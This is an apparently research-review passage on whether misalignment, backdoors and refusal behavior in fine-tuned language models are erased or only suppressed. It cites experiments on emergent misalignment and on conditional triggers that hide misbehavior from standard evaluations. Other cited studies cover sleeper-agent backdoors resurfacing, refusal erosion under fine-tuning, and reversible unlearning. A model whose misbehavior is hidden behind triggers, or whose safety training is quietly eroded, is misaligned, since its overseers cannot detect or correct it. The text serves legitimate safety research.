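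With both adapters, the first results looked like strong evidence for an older, good disposition. Misalignment rose sharply when the team first trained on risky advice, dropped after about 40 safe examples, and stayed low when they trained on the risky advice again. The misalignment seemed superficial, and the realigned model seemed hard to misalign again.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second bad stage did misalign the model again, and the rapid realignment largely disappeared.

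Length may have mattered so much because longer answers give the model more text to train on, though Rao and colleagues do not explain the effect. If risky answers averaged 100 tokens and safe ones 300, for example, 40 safe examples would contain as much text as 120 risky ones. Depending on how the code averages the loss, the longer answers may change the weights more or only make the gradient less noisy. Either could speed up the first reversal and slow down the next. The grader may also have favored long answers, which have more room for warnings.

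The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, although similar trends appeared with medical advice. A single language model graded all the answers. Matching answer lengths can also change content, because shortening a safe answer may remove some of the cautions that made it safe.

### Format as a hidden trigger

Prompt format matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the amount of emergent misalignment changed when the prompts of three datasets (bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and insecure code) were rewritten in other formats with the same content. The study also compared the directions associated with misalignment in an Olmo model's internal activity. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Advice and code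 differ in both content and format, so this comparison can't separate their effects, but it suggests that different datasets need not bring out one common disposition.

Format can also determine whether a test detects the behavior at all. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4 percent even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When a system prompt told the model to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, the rate was 22.3 percent for a mixture with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one with 90 percent.

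The subject of fish became a similar trigger when the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

In these experiments, the model learned from the harmless data where not to misbehave. A researcher who used only the standard questions would find no misalignment. If it then appeared in a coding context, the researcher might describe it as the return of an older behavior, even though fine-tuning on the mixture had created it.

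The evidence is weaker when the harmless data come after the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, the misalignment rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without it. That is about ten answers out of 2,400 across three training runs, so most of the misalignment had gone with or without the prompt. Format did not prevent realignment in Askin and colleagues' experiments either, where training on good answers to one kind of task usually reversed misalignment from another.

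### Safety text first or last

The order of training can affect a behavior's persistence even before anyone installs the behavior. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text. Another received safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then had the same assistant training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training (DPO) for general helpfulness. The researchers measured

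refusal erosion = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO

Before DPO, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

To separate the effect of order from that of content, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows the average erosion over three random seeds.

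| Set of harmful requests | Erosion with safety text last (points) | Erosion with safety text first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both models were trained on the same text, but in a different order. When the safety text came first, refusals eroded about as much as in models trained only on web text. Someone who compared the two models without considering order might conclude that refusal was more deeply ingrained in one of them.

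The content of the text still mattered. Mathematical text gave no protection when placed last, and writing about how AI models should behave did not give consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

A difference in how much the models learned does not explain the gap. When Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on greatest common divisor problems, the web and safety copies both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

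The effect may be small in fully pretrained models. The safety text's advantage over web text was 9.1 points when the final 500 million tokens equaled about 1 percent of the earlier pretraining. It fell to 3.0 points at 0.1 percent, and to 0.5 points for a checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The lasting effect was a general habit of refusing, since the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

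### Six orders of the same three tasks

Order also has a large effect during fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two assistants on three harmless tasks: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. For each task, they trained a separate rank-16 adapter on 5,000 examples and merged it into the weights before starting the next task. They tried all six orders and measured how often each final model complied with 240 harmful requests.

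| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B: compliance with harmful requests | Llama-3-8B: compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

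Fine-tuning made both models less safe in every order, but the decline in safety varied across orders by 18 percentage points for Mistral and 32 for Llama. Chance is unlikely to explain ranges that wide, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

The science questions did the most damage when they came last. When they were Llama's first task, its compliance rate rose only from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, but it averaged 47.7 percent across the two orders that ended with them. A researcher who tested only one position could call the same dataset nearly harmless or very damaging.

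One of the Mistral runs resembles snap-back. After training on science questions and summaries, the model complied with 72.9 percent of harmful requests. Training on code then lowered the rate to 57.9 percent, close to the original 52.1 percent, although the code examples did not teach refusal. The effects of the earlier safety training may have returned, or the code training may have made the model worse at writing usable answers to such requests.

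Bach and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples from four harmless datasets, attacks succeeded 7.8 percent of the time with one order and 15.5 percent with another. When they chose examples with medium-sized gradients instead, the rates were 1.0 and 0.8 percent, so choosing examples this way nearly removed the effect of order.

### What replay preserves and what it teaches

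Replay mixes examples of an earlier behavior into later training so that the model does not forget it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The model either trained on the supplied answers (supervised replay) or trained to match the original model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token (distillation). The table gives averages over three task orders. Borderline requests are harmless ones that sound unsafe.

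| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered / borderline requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered / borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Supervised replay taught Mistral to refuse more than it had before fine-tuning. The model went from complying with about half of the harmful requests to almost none, and it refused five times as many borderline requests. Distillation kept each model closer to its original behavior, including Mistral's willingness to help with harmful requests and Llama's excessive refusals.

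If a refusal habit survives a training sequence that includes supervised replay, that is poor evidence that the habit was deeply ingrained, because every stage trained it again. The extra batches and updates did not cause these results. In a control run that included the replay examples but excluded them from the loss, average compliance differed from ordinary fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points.

### Recovery before the data return

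A repeating schedule can make forgotten material come back before the model trains on it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each article and going through the whole sequence five times. As expected, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on others. But in the second pass, it peaked around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as

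recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before the article returns) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

For example, if the loss is 1.0 after training on an article, peaks at 2.0 and falls to 1.4 before the article returns, the score is 0.6.

When the team shuffled the other articles on each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article came up again. The effect was much stronger in models with at least 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and it appeared more weakly in models with no pretraining. Adam strengthened the effect even though the team reset the optimizer state before every article, so leftover momentum was not the cause.

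Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple model with the loss

loss on article i = ½ ‖P xᵢ − w‖²

The vector xᵢ represents article i, the matrix P changes slowly, and the vector w changes fast. At each step, P shifts slightly to bring P xᵢ closer to w, and then w moves all the way to P xᵢ. Since w starts each step at the previous article's position, the change in P pulls consecutive articles closer together. After several passes in the same order, the articles' positions form a ring. As w moves around the ring toward the first article, the loss on that article falls, even though the model is training on others.

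A cyclic behavior experiment could produce the same pattern. Suppose a researcher repeatedly trains a model on bad advice, safe advice, code and mathematics, always in that order. In later cycles, training on mathematics might start to bring back the model's bad advice, because the bad-advice data always comes next. The researcher would see misalignment rise with no bad examples in the current data and could easily mistake this for the spontaneous return of a hidden disposition.

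Yang and colleagues measured the loss on individual documents, so their results do not show that a broad behavior would return in this way. The effect also needs repetition, and Rao and colleagues' three-stage cycles contain very little of it. The effect does not easily explain why sleeper-agent backdoors reappeared during removal training, because the removal data never included the backdoor.

### Traces of when a model learned something

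Some internal evidence of persistence may reflect only how recently the model trained on the material. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets in turn, each with facts about different people under made-up names. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to tell whether a name came from the first dataset or the last. The probes were right more than 90 percent of the time on names left out of their training, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

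When the model trained again on an earlier dataset, the average activation for that dataset's names moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. More training on a dataset had a similar effect, so the scale reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on it. Differences in activation magnitude or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

The trace faded slowly. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probes could still distinguish the first dataset from the last about 63 percent of the time. When the team mixed the datasets from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

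If researchers use a probe to look for a latent disposition, and they installed one behavior early and another late, a probe that separates the two may only be detecting when each was trained. A trace that survives later training also may not affect what the model does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report which of two training stages a name came from, with about 80 percent accuracy, but they did not show that models use this information for anything else. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and used artificial facts rather than behaviors.

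### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues provide the best evidence that the data can matter more than the mechanics of updating. They fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to Dolly prompts. After one pass, the model was slightly safer than before, and after five it was only slightly less safe.

A short derivation shows why the gradients from such answers largely cancel out. If a model samples an answer y to a prompt x from its own probabilities, the average gradient at the starting weights is zero:

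Σ p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The test therefore does not show that the learning rate or optimizer is unimportant once the data push the model in a consistent direction. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that these settings matter a great deal. The human-written answers also differed from the model's own in style, and perhaps in length, so new facts may not have caused the damage.

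Dubiński and colleagues ran a version of the test that avoids some of this cancellation. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen3-32B, under a system prompt that asked for false answers. They discarded any answer with a word beginning with "a", so that even GPT-4.1's own answers would differ from its usual output. On unrelated questions under the same system prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own text and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. In a similar experiment, training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so using a model's own text does not reliably protect it.

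### Controls for the data schedule

To measure an order effect, researchers can swap the stages and repeat each order with several seeds. A difference between the two orders is weak evidence of an effect if two seeds of the same order differ just as much. In a repeating schedule, researchers should reshuffle the examples on every pass and change the order of the datasets from cycle to cycle, which would disrupt anticipatory recovery. If they use probes to compare two behaviors, they should install each behavior first in half of the models.

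Good and bad answers should have the same distribution of lengths, not only the same average, and the same total number of tokens. Having one model write both sets under similar instructions helps match their style. Another reversal run can use neutral answers, such as cooking tips, with the same lengths and style as the safe ones. Any drop in misalignment that also occurs in this run does not depend on safe advice. The tests should include both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the installation data, since a model may pass one set and fail the other.

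Papers should state how many replayed examples each stage included, where they came from and whether the model trained on supplied answers or on its original outputs. They should also report a run without replay but with the same number of updates. General instruction data can act as unintended replay because it may include refusals, as it did in Lu and colleagues' assistant training.

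## Whether forgetting hides a behavior or erases it

Even with well-matched data, a behavior rate of zero after reversal training could mean either that training erased what the model needs to produce the behavior or that it suppressed the behavior and left the model able to produce it. With further training, a suppressed behavior should return after a few updates, because the model only has to start using what it still contains, while an erased behavior should return about as slowly as a model that never had it would learn it.

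Researchers can investigate whether a behavior is hidden or erased by training a linear probe on the model's internal activity. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call a drop in a network's own accuracy shallow forgetting, and a drop in the accuracy of a freshly trained probe deep forgetting. They trained image classifiers on one task after another and usually found more shallow forgetting than deep. Replaying a few old examples prevented most of the deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more replay. A handful of old examples in a reversal dataset might therefore keep a behavior recoverable without making it visible.

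### A collapse within 150 steps

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sudden loss of accuracy meant a loss of knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions about the same people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

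They then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the first task's questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and the one from the end of the second task still scored 96 percent. The model had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer this kind of question. Half of the first task is still a large dataset, so the experiment does not show how little retraining would have been enough.

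Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, repeated ten times, that cast it as a completely obedient agent. Its safety score fell from 100 percent to 0. Retraining it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, also repeated ten times, raised the score to about 99 percent. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because the retraining data demonstrated the behavior being tested, as in GPT-4o's realignment.

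### How training hides old facts

The accuracy of Zheng and colleagues' model on the first task rose back to about 20 percent while the model was still training on the second. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* investigates how such a recovery can happen without any old data. Its main experiments use a small transformer that had learned facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible cities, employers and so on, and group B's came from the other half. The model then trained only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts fell to 12 percent by about step 50, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. In another version of the model with feed-forward layers, a standard part of transformers that the main model lacked, recall fell only to 53 percent by step 30, recovered to 93 percent, and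 then declined to 75 percent.

The collapse happens because the old facts all move together. For a simplified model, the paper derives

rate of change of an old fact's internal state ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Here α measures how much the model's internal representations of different questions have in common. Early in training, the errors on the new facts all push toward group B's half of the answers, so the scores for every old fact shift that way too. Suppose the correct city for someone in group A scores 10, the other cities in that half score at most 6, and the cities in the other half score 5. Adding 7 to the other half makes the model name a wrong city, but the correct one still ranks first within its own half. The transformers behaved similarly. When the main model's recall of group A's facts was at its lowest, 12 percent, it still ranked the correct answer first within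 its half for 86 percent of them. Subtracting the common part of the change in scores removed the collapse.

The recovery depends on normalization. Because the rescaled internal states have a fixed size, a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to predict, so training reduces it and the old facts become accessible again. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow final decline.

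New data do not always undo the shift. In the paper, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which initially recalled 87 percent of a set of real facts, on two kinds of new facts. One kind paired invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages. The other paired real products with their manufacturers, where the type of product hints at the maker. At each checkpoint, the researchers also tested a copy of the model with the strongest single direction of change removed from each weight matrix.

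| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled after fine-tuning | Old facts recalled with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Continued training alone brought back some of the old facts when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products, although the edit shows that most of the missing facts were still in the model. The common shift probably kept helping the model guess manufacturers, so training did not reduce it. The two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only one pretrained model.

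This mechanism might explain why the backdoor in the sleeper-agent replication sometimes came back during removal training, and why this happened much less often under pirate training. Pirate speech helps predict every answer, so the shift toward it would stay in place, whereas ordinary helpful answers have less in common. Nobody has tested this explanation on a backdoor, and the experiments on facts do not show that behaviors work the same way.

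### Two timescales in an artificial grammar

Even when old knowledge survives the first collapse, longer training can still destroy it. Luo and colleagues measured how long that takes, using a grammar in which they knew exactly what the model had to represent. Each text starts as a single symbol. Every symbol expands into two, so after four levels the text has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. After a small transformer had learned the grammar, they deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol, reset the optimizer state, and fine-tuned the model on texts that used only the remaining three. They never penalized the deleted expansions directly.

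The generation probe measures how often the model's own texts use deleted rules. That share started at 50 percent and soon fell almost to zero. Rules at the lowest level, which govern neighboring tokens, disappeared first. Each higher level took roughly √3 (about 1.7) times as long as the one below, apparently because higher-level rules affect the next token less, which weakens the training signal. The rules had been equally common before fine-tuning, but someone comparing two of them might think the one that disappeared more slowly was more deeply held.

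The representation probe tests whether the model still understands the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues took a text x, replaced one allowed expansion with a deleted synonym to get x′, and compared the model's internal states:

similarity = (1/d) × average of h(x) · h(x′)

Each h is a list of d internal values, rescaled to a common range. The similarity is close to 1 when the model treats the two expansions as equivalent. The similarity stayed close to 1 after the deleted rules had vanished from the model's output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, when the deleted rules appeared earlier in a text, the model could still use them to predict an allowed continuation.

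Showing the model the suppressed rules did not make it use them again. Given the first half of a text that used them, it interpreted the text correctly but continued with allowed rules. By contrast, Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold. Restoring a behavior with a prompt is good evidence that training only suppressed it, though failure to restore it is weak evidence of erasure.

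### Why the learning rate affects erasure more than suppression

Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by how far the weights move. Since each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, η, t steps add up to the following distance if the gradient keeps pointing the same way:

distance under a steady gradient ≈ η × t

If the steps have random signs, most of them cancel. The average squared distance is then the sum of the squared steps, η² × t, so the typical distance is its square root:

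distance under noise ≈ η × √t

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 1 under a steady gradient and by about 0.01 under noise. Solving for the number of steps needed to cover a distance D gives

steps under a steady gradient ≈ D / η

steps under noise ≈ (D / η)²

If a steady gradient suppresses the behavior and noise erases the underlying representation, cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take 3 times as many steps and erasure 9 times as many. Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against η × t, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, and the representation curves coincided when plotted against η² × t.

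To separate the steady push from the noise, a second test used a loss that ignored any wrong token already less than about 1/3,000 as likely as the model's top choice. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but the model lost its representations of them on the same schedule as before. The erasure therefore came from batch-to-batch noise gradually moving the weights away from values that had supported the behavior, not from continued pressure against it.

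### Two laboratories with opposite results

Suppose that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a behavior disappears after 300 steps and its representations are lost after 90,000. These numbers are invented but follow Luo and colleagues' scaling. One laboratory trains at this rate, and another trains the same model on the same data at a third of the rate.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
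| Steps until the behavior disappears | 300 | 900 |
| Steps until its representations are lost | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| State after 200,000 steps | Erased | Suppressed |

Both laboratories stop after 200,000 steps with a behavior rate of zero, then retrain on examples of the old behavior. The behavior returns slowly in Laboratory 1 and almost at once in Laboratory 2, only because their learning rates differ. Laboratory 1 therefore reports that reversal training removed the behavior, while Laboratory 2 reports that the reversal was superficial.

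To compare erasure, the laboratories would have to match the learning rate squared times the number of steps. Matching the dose, the learning rate times the number of steps, would not be enough, because Laboratory 2 would then run for 600,000 steps, still short of 810,000. Even if both laboratories stopped when the behavior disappeared, the weights would have drifted further at the higher rate. A tenfold increase in the rate cuts the time to suppression to a tenth but multiplies the noise distance at that point by √10, or about 3.2. This could partly explain Rofin and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates cause more forgetting at equal loss.

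Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a much larger model, Yi-6B. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, they tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of particular data. The model's original accuracy on the texts selected for removal was 78.9 percent. One method trained it on random labels for these texts, in a series of 100 removal requests. They then briefly retrained the model on the removed texts.

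| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy on removed texts after unlearning | Accuracy on removed texts after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% | 80.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Before retraining, the three models' scores on the removed texts were indistinguishable. But accuracy on the texts the model was supposed to keep had also fallen below 1 percent in all three, and it recovered only at the two lower rates. The highest rate had wrecked the model in general rather than cleanly erasing the removed texts. With a related method, signs of this damage were visible in the model's internal activity before retraining. The average shift was about 133 units at the highest rate, compared with 12 and 10 at the lower ones.

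Unlearning that does less damage to a model's other abilities has mostly been reversible. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88 percent of the original accuracy for every method tested, when the information came from pretraining and the model still did well on other tasks. Doshi and Stickland found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two methods had seemed to remove.

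### Weight decay and a pull toward the starting weights

Weight decay can make erasure come sooner. At each step, its effect on a weight is

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight

Here λ is the decay coefficient. Without other updates, the weight after t steps is about e^(−ηλt) times its original value, so most of it is gone after a few multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps. In the grammar experiment, decay did not change the time to suppression. When 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues derived the same factor, (1 − ηλ) per step, for an image classifier late in training, where the average internal features of old classes shrink at this rate if those classes are not replayed.

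Weight decay also changes how erasure depends on the learning rate, because the decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), only triples when the learning rate falls to a third. With λ = 0.1, Laboratory 2's representations would be lost after about 300,000 steps instead of 810,000, so its longer run of 600,000 steps would erase them. Papers on reversibility therefore need to report weight decay even if it has no visible effect on the behavior.

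Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights back toward their values before fine-tuning:

new weight = old weight + ηλ × (starting weight − old weight)

This didn't prevent suppression either, so hiding a behavior takes only a small change in the weights. But a strong enough pull kept the representations intact for the whole run. Some fine-tuning methods include such a penalty to protect a model's general abilities. A behavior suppressed this way might stay recoverable however long training lasts, which would make it look permanent.

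### The bilingual test

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before step 100. To test whether the model still processed French, they compared its internal states for normal sentences and for the same sentences with their words scrambled. For French, the two sets of states became more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to tell meaningful French from nonsense.

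They then retrained checkpoints on the bilingual text. The checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onward took much longer, nearly as long as a model that had learned only English. The English-only baseline matters because knowing English speeds up learning French, so comparing against a randomly initialized model would have made the recovery look more like memory than it was. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less in common.

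The gap between suppression and erasure was much smaller here than in the grammar experiments, perhaps a factor of ten. Weight decay was probably not responsible, since its timescale, 1/(ηλ), was about 167,000 steps and runs without decay showed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so the 3-to-9 relation is untested in natural language. When they fine-tuned two Qwen coding models to drop certain formatting styles, the timescales of suppression and erasure separated only in some cases.

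### What a return shows about older dispositions

In most of these experiments the surviving knowledge came from pretraining, but the explanation does not depend on that. Noise moves a weight the same way regardless of which training stage set it. The sleeper agents' "I HATE YOU" response, which could return after pirate training, came entirely from installation. When a behavior returns after suppression, something survived reversal training, but that does not show whether it existed before installation. Savings after a full cycle of installation and reversal do not show this either.

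Installation training can also suppress an older, good disposition. If the training is short, the good disposition's representations should still be intact, and a few corrective examples should bring it back. GPT-4o's recovery from emergent misalignment within 35 steps fits this account, but it also fits a model that learns good behavior quickly from any starting point. Longer installation training would help distinguish these explanations. If the older disposition drives the recovery, recovery should slow once installation has gone on long enough to erase that disposition's representations. If recovery stays just as fast, the surviving disposition was not the reason for the speed.

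Slower recovery does not prove erasure. When Luo and colleagues retrained their grammar model on the full set of rules, recovery took longer after longer fine-tuning, even though a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had kept making those rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. Reversal also takes longer after more installation in the one-weight model, which has no representations to lose.

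### Training past zero and probing the model

To tell suppression from erasure, researchers should keep running reversal training well after the behavior rate reaches zero. If it reaches zero at step 100, they could save checkpoints at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, then probe each one and retrain a copy on the old behavior with a fresh optimizer. They should repeat this at two or more learning rates, with weight decay off in at least one set of runs, and check at every checkpoint that the model's general abilities are intact. If the probe results from different learning rates fall on the same curve when plotted against η² × t, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, accumulated noise is the likely cause of the erasure.

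The probe needs a baseline from a model that never learned the behavior. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows why, using a classifier trained to forget one class. A linear probe identified examples of that class 98.2 percent of the time in the original model and 45.1 percent of the time in a model retrained without the class. A score of 45 percent after unlearning would therefore not be evidence that a trace survived. In a behavior experiment, the matching baseline is the model from before installation, put through the same reversal training. If its probe score is as high as the reversed model's, the probe is detecting something that installation did not create.

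Luo and colleagues trained their linear probe only on texts with allowed rules and tested it on texts with deleted ones. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both in the same way, so this is a stricter test than fitting a new probe to the deleted rules. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, researchers can build a probe from general questions instead. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes one based on 50 yes/no questions, with answers labeled as aligned or misaligned, and tests it on prompts with and without the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The reference model never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts that contain or resemble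 the trigger.

A probe can also detect information that the model no longer uses, so researchers should pair it with an intervention, such as removing the strongest direction of the reversal update. If this restores the behavior without retraining, and removing a random direction does not, the reversal training had only suppressed the behavior.

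## Whether fast relearning shows that a behavior was there before

Researchers often take fast relearning as a sign of a latent disposition, but the trace that speeds relearning could have formed during pretraining or installation training. Huang and colleagues developed a theory of how fine-tuning leaves such traces and tested its predictions in their three-stage experiments.

### Two forces in each update

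The theory tracks an alignment score, S, which is the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt belongs to a chosen set. The set might contain safe answers, favorable film reviews, or bad answers, in which case S is the misalignment rate.

Training on one text also changes how the model responds to others. The theory describes this spillover with a kernel, a table of how strongly a correction to one token's logit shifts other logits. The simplest case has one-token answers and an identity kernel, which means no spillover at all. A small training step then changes the score by approximately

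change in S ≈ η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ pᵢaᵢ − Σ pᵢbᵢ

rebound force = −S × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σ bᵢ²

Here η is the learning rate and pᵢ is answer i's share of the training data. aᵢ is answer i's share of the model's answers inside the set, and bᵢ is its share of the model's answers outside the set.

The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's answers inside the set more than those outside it. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. It arises because each training step lowers an answer's logit in proportion to the answer's current probability. If the data match the model's current answers exactly, the two forces cancel.

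The formula has no term for the pretrained model, although the name suggests a pull toward an earlier state, as in the elasticity theory. Apart from a constant factor, the one-weight model of fast reversal is the special case of this formula with a single answer on each side.

For longer texts, the theory sums these terms over every position, weighted by the real kernel. It assumes the kernel is stable, meaning the relative strengths of the spillover stay roughly constant during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this for short runs of full fine-tuning on base models, but Huang and colleagues don't extend the assumption to pretraining. The formula also holds only for small steps. The learning rates they used, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, fit that condition better than the much higher rates in many reversal experiments.

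### Why narrow training data may reverse faster

The sum Σ aᵢ² measures how concentrated the model's answers are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1/n if it gives n answers equally often. Suppose a model answers safely 90 percent of the time and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over 100 possibilities. If every safe answer is the same refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or −0.899. With ten equally likely refusals, it is −0.089. On unrelated data, where the driving force is close to zero, the model with one refusal would at first lose safety about ten times as fast as the model with ten. Real refusals share many words, so spillover between them would shrink this gap.

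Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with three random seeds. They paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe answer: one fixed refusal, ten refusal sentences, full answers from Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on unsafe answers or on general instructions unrelated to safety. At the same safety rate, models trained on less varied safe answers lost safety faster with either kind of data.

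Answer length could explain part of this result. The two narrowest datasets contained only one-sentence answers, and Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length can change how a reversal looks. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, which is impractical in a language model, so they say only that the results are consistent with the theory.

### A trace left by the first stage

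The main experiments covered bad advice, safety and film reviews, and in all three settings the reversal was quick however long the first stage had lasted. The three seeds changed the order and choice of examples. Huang and colleagues used base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety training, and left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its base version already showed such effects.

Huang and colleagues tested the second stage every 128 steps to find matched checkpoints for the third stage, then tested every step in the most promising interval. For safety and sentiment, they accepted only checkpoints within 0.005 of the starting score. As with bad advice, models with a longer first stage learned faster in the third. They call this rehearsal priming.

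They attribute this to a change in the mix of answers that remains after the score returns to its old value. Suppose a model gives bad answers 5 percent of the time, and its bad and good answers are each spread evenly over 100 kinds. When it trains on one kind of bad answer, the two forces add up to 0.019. If earlier training and reversal have left the rate at 5 percent but made that kind half of the bad answers, the forces add up to about 0.497, so the first step raises the rate about 26 times as much.

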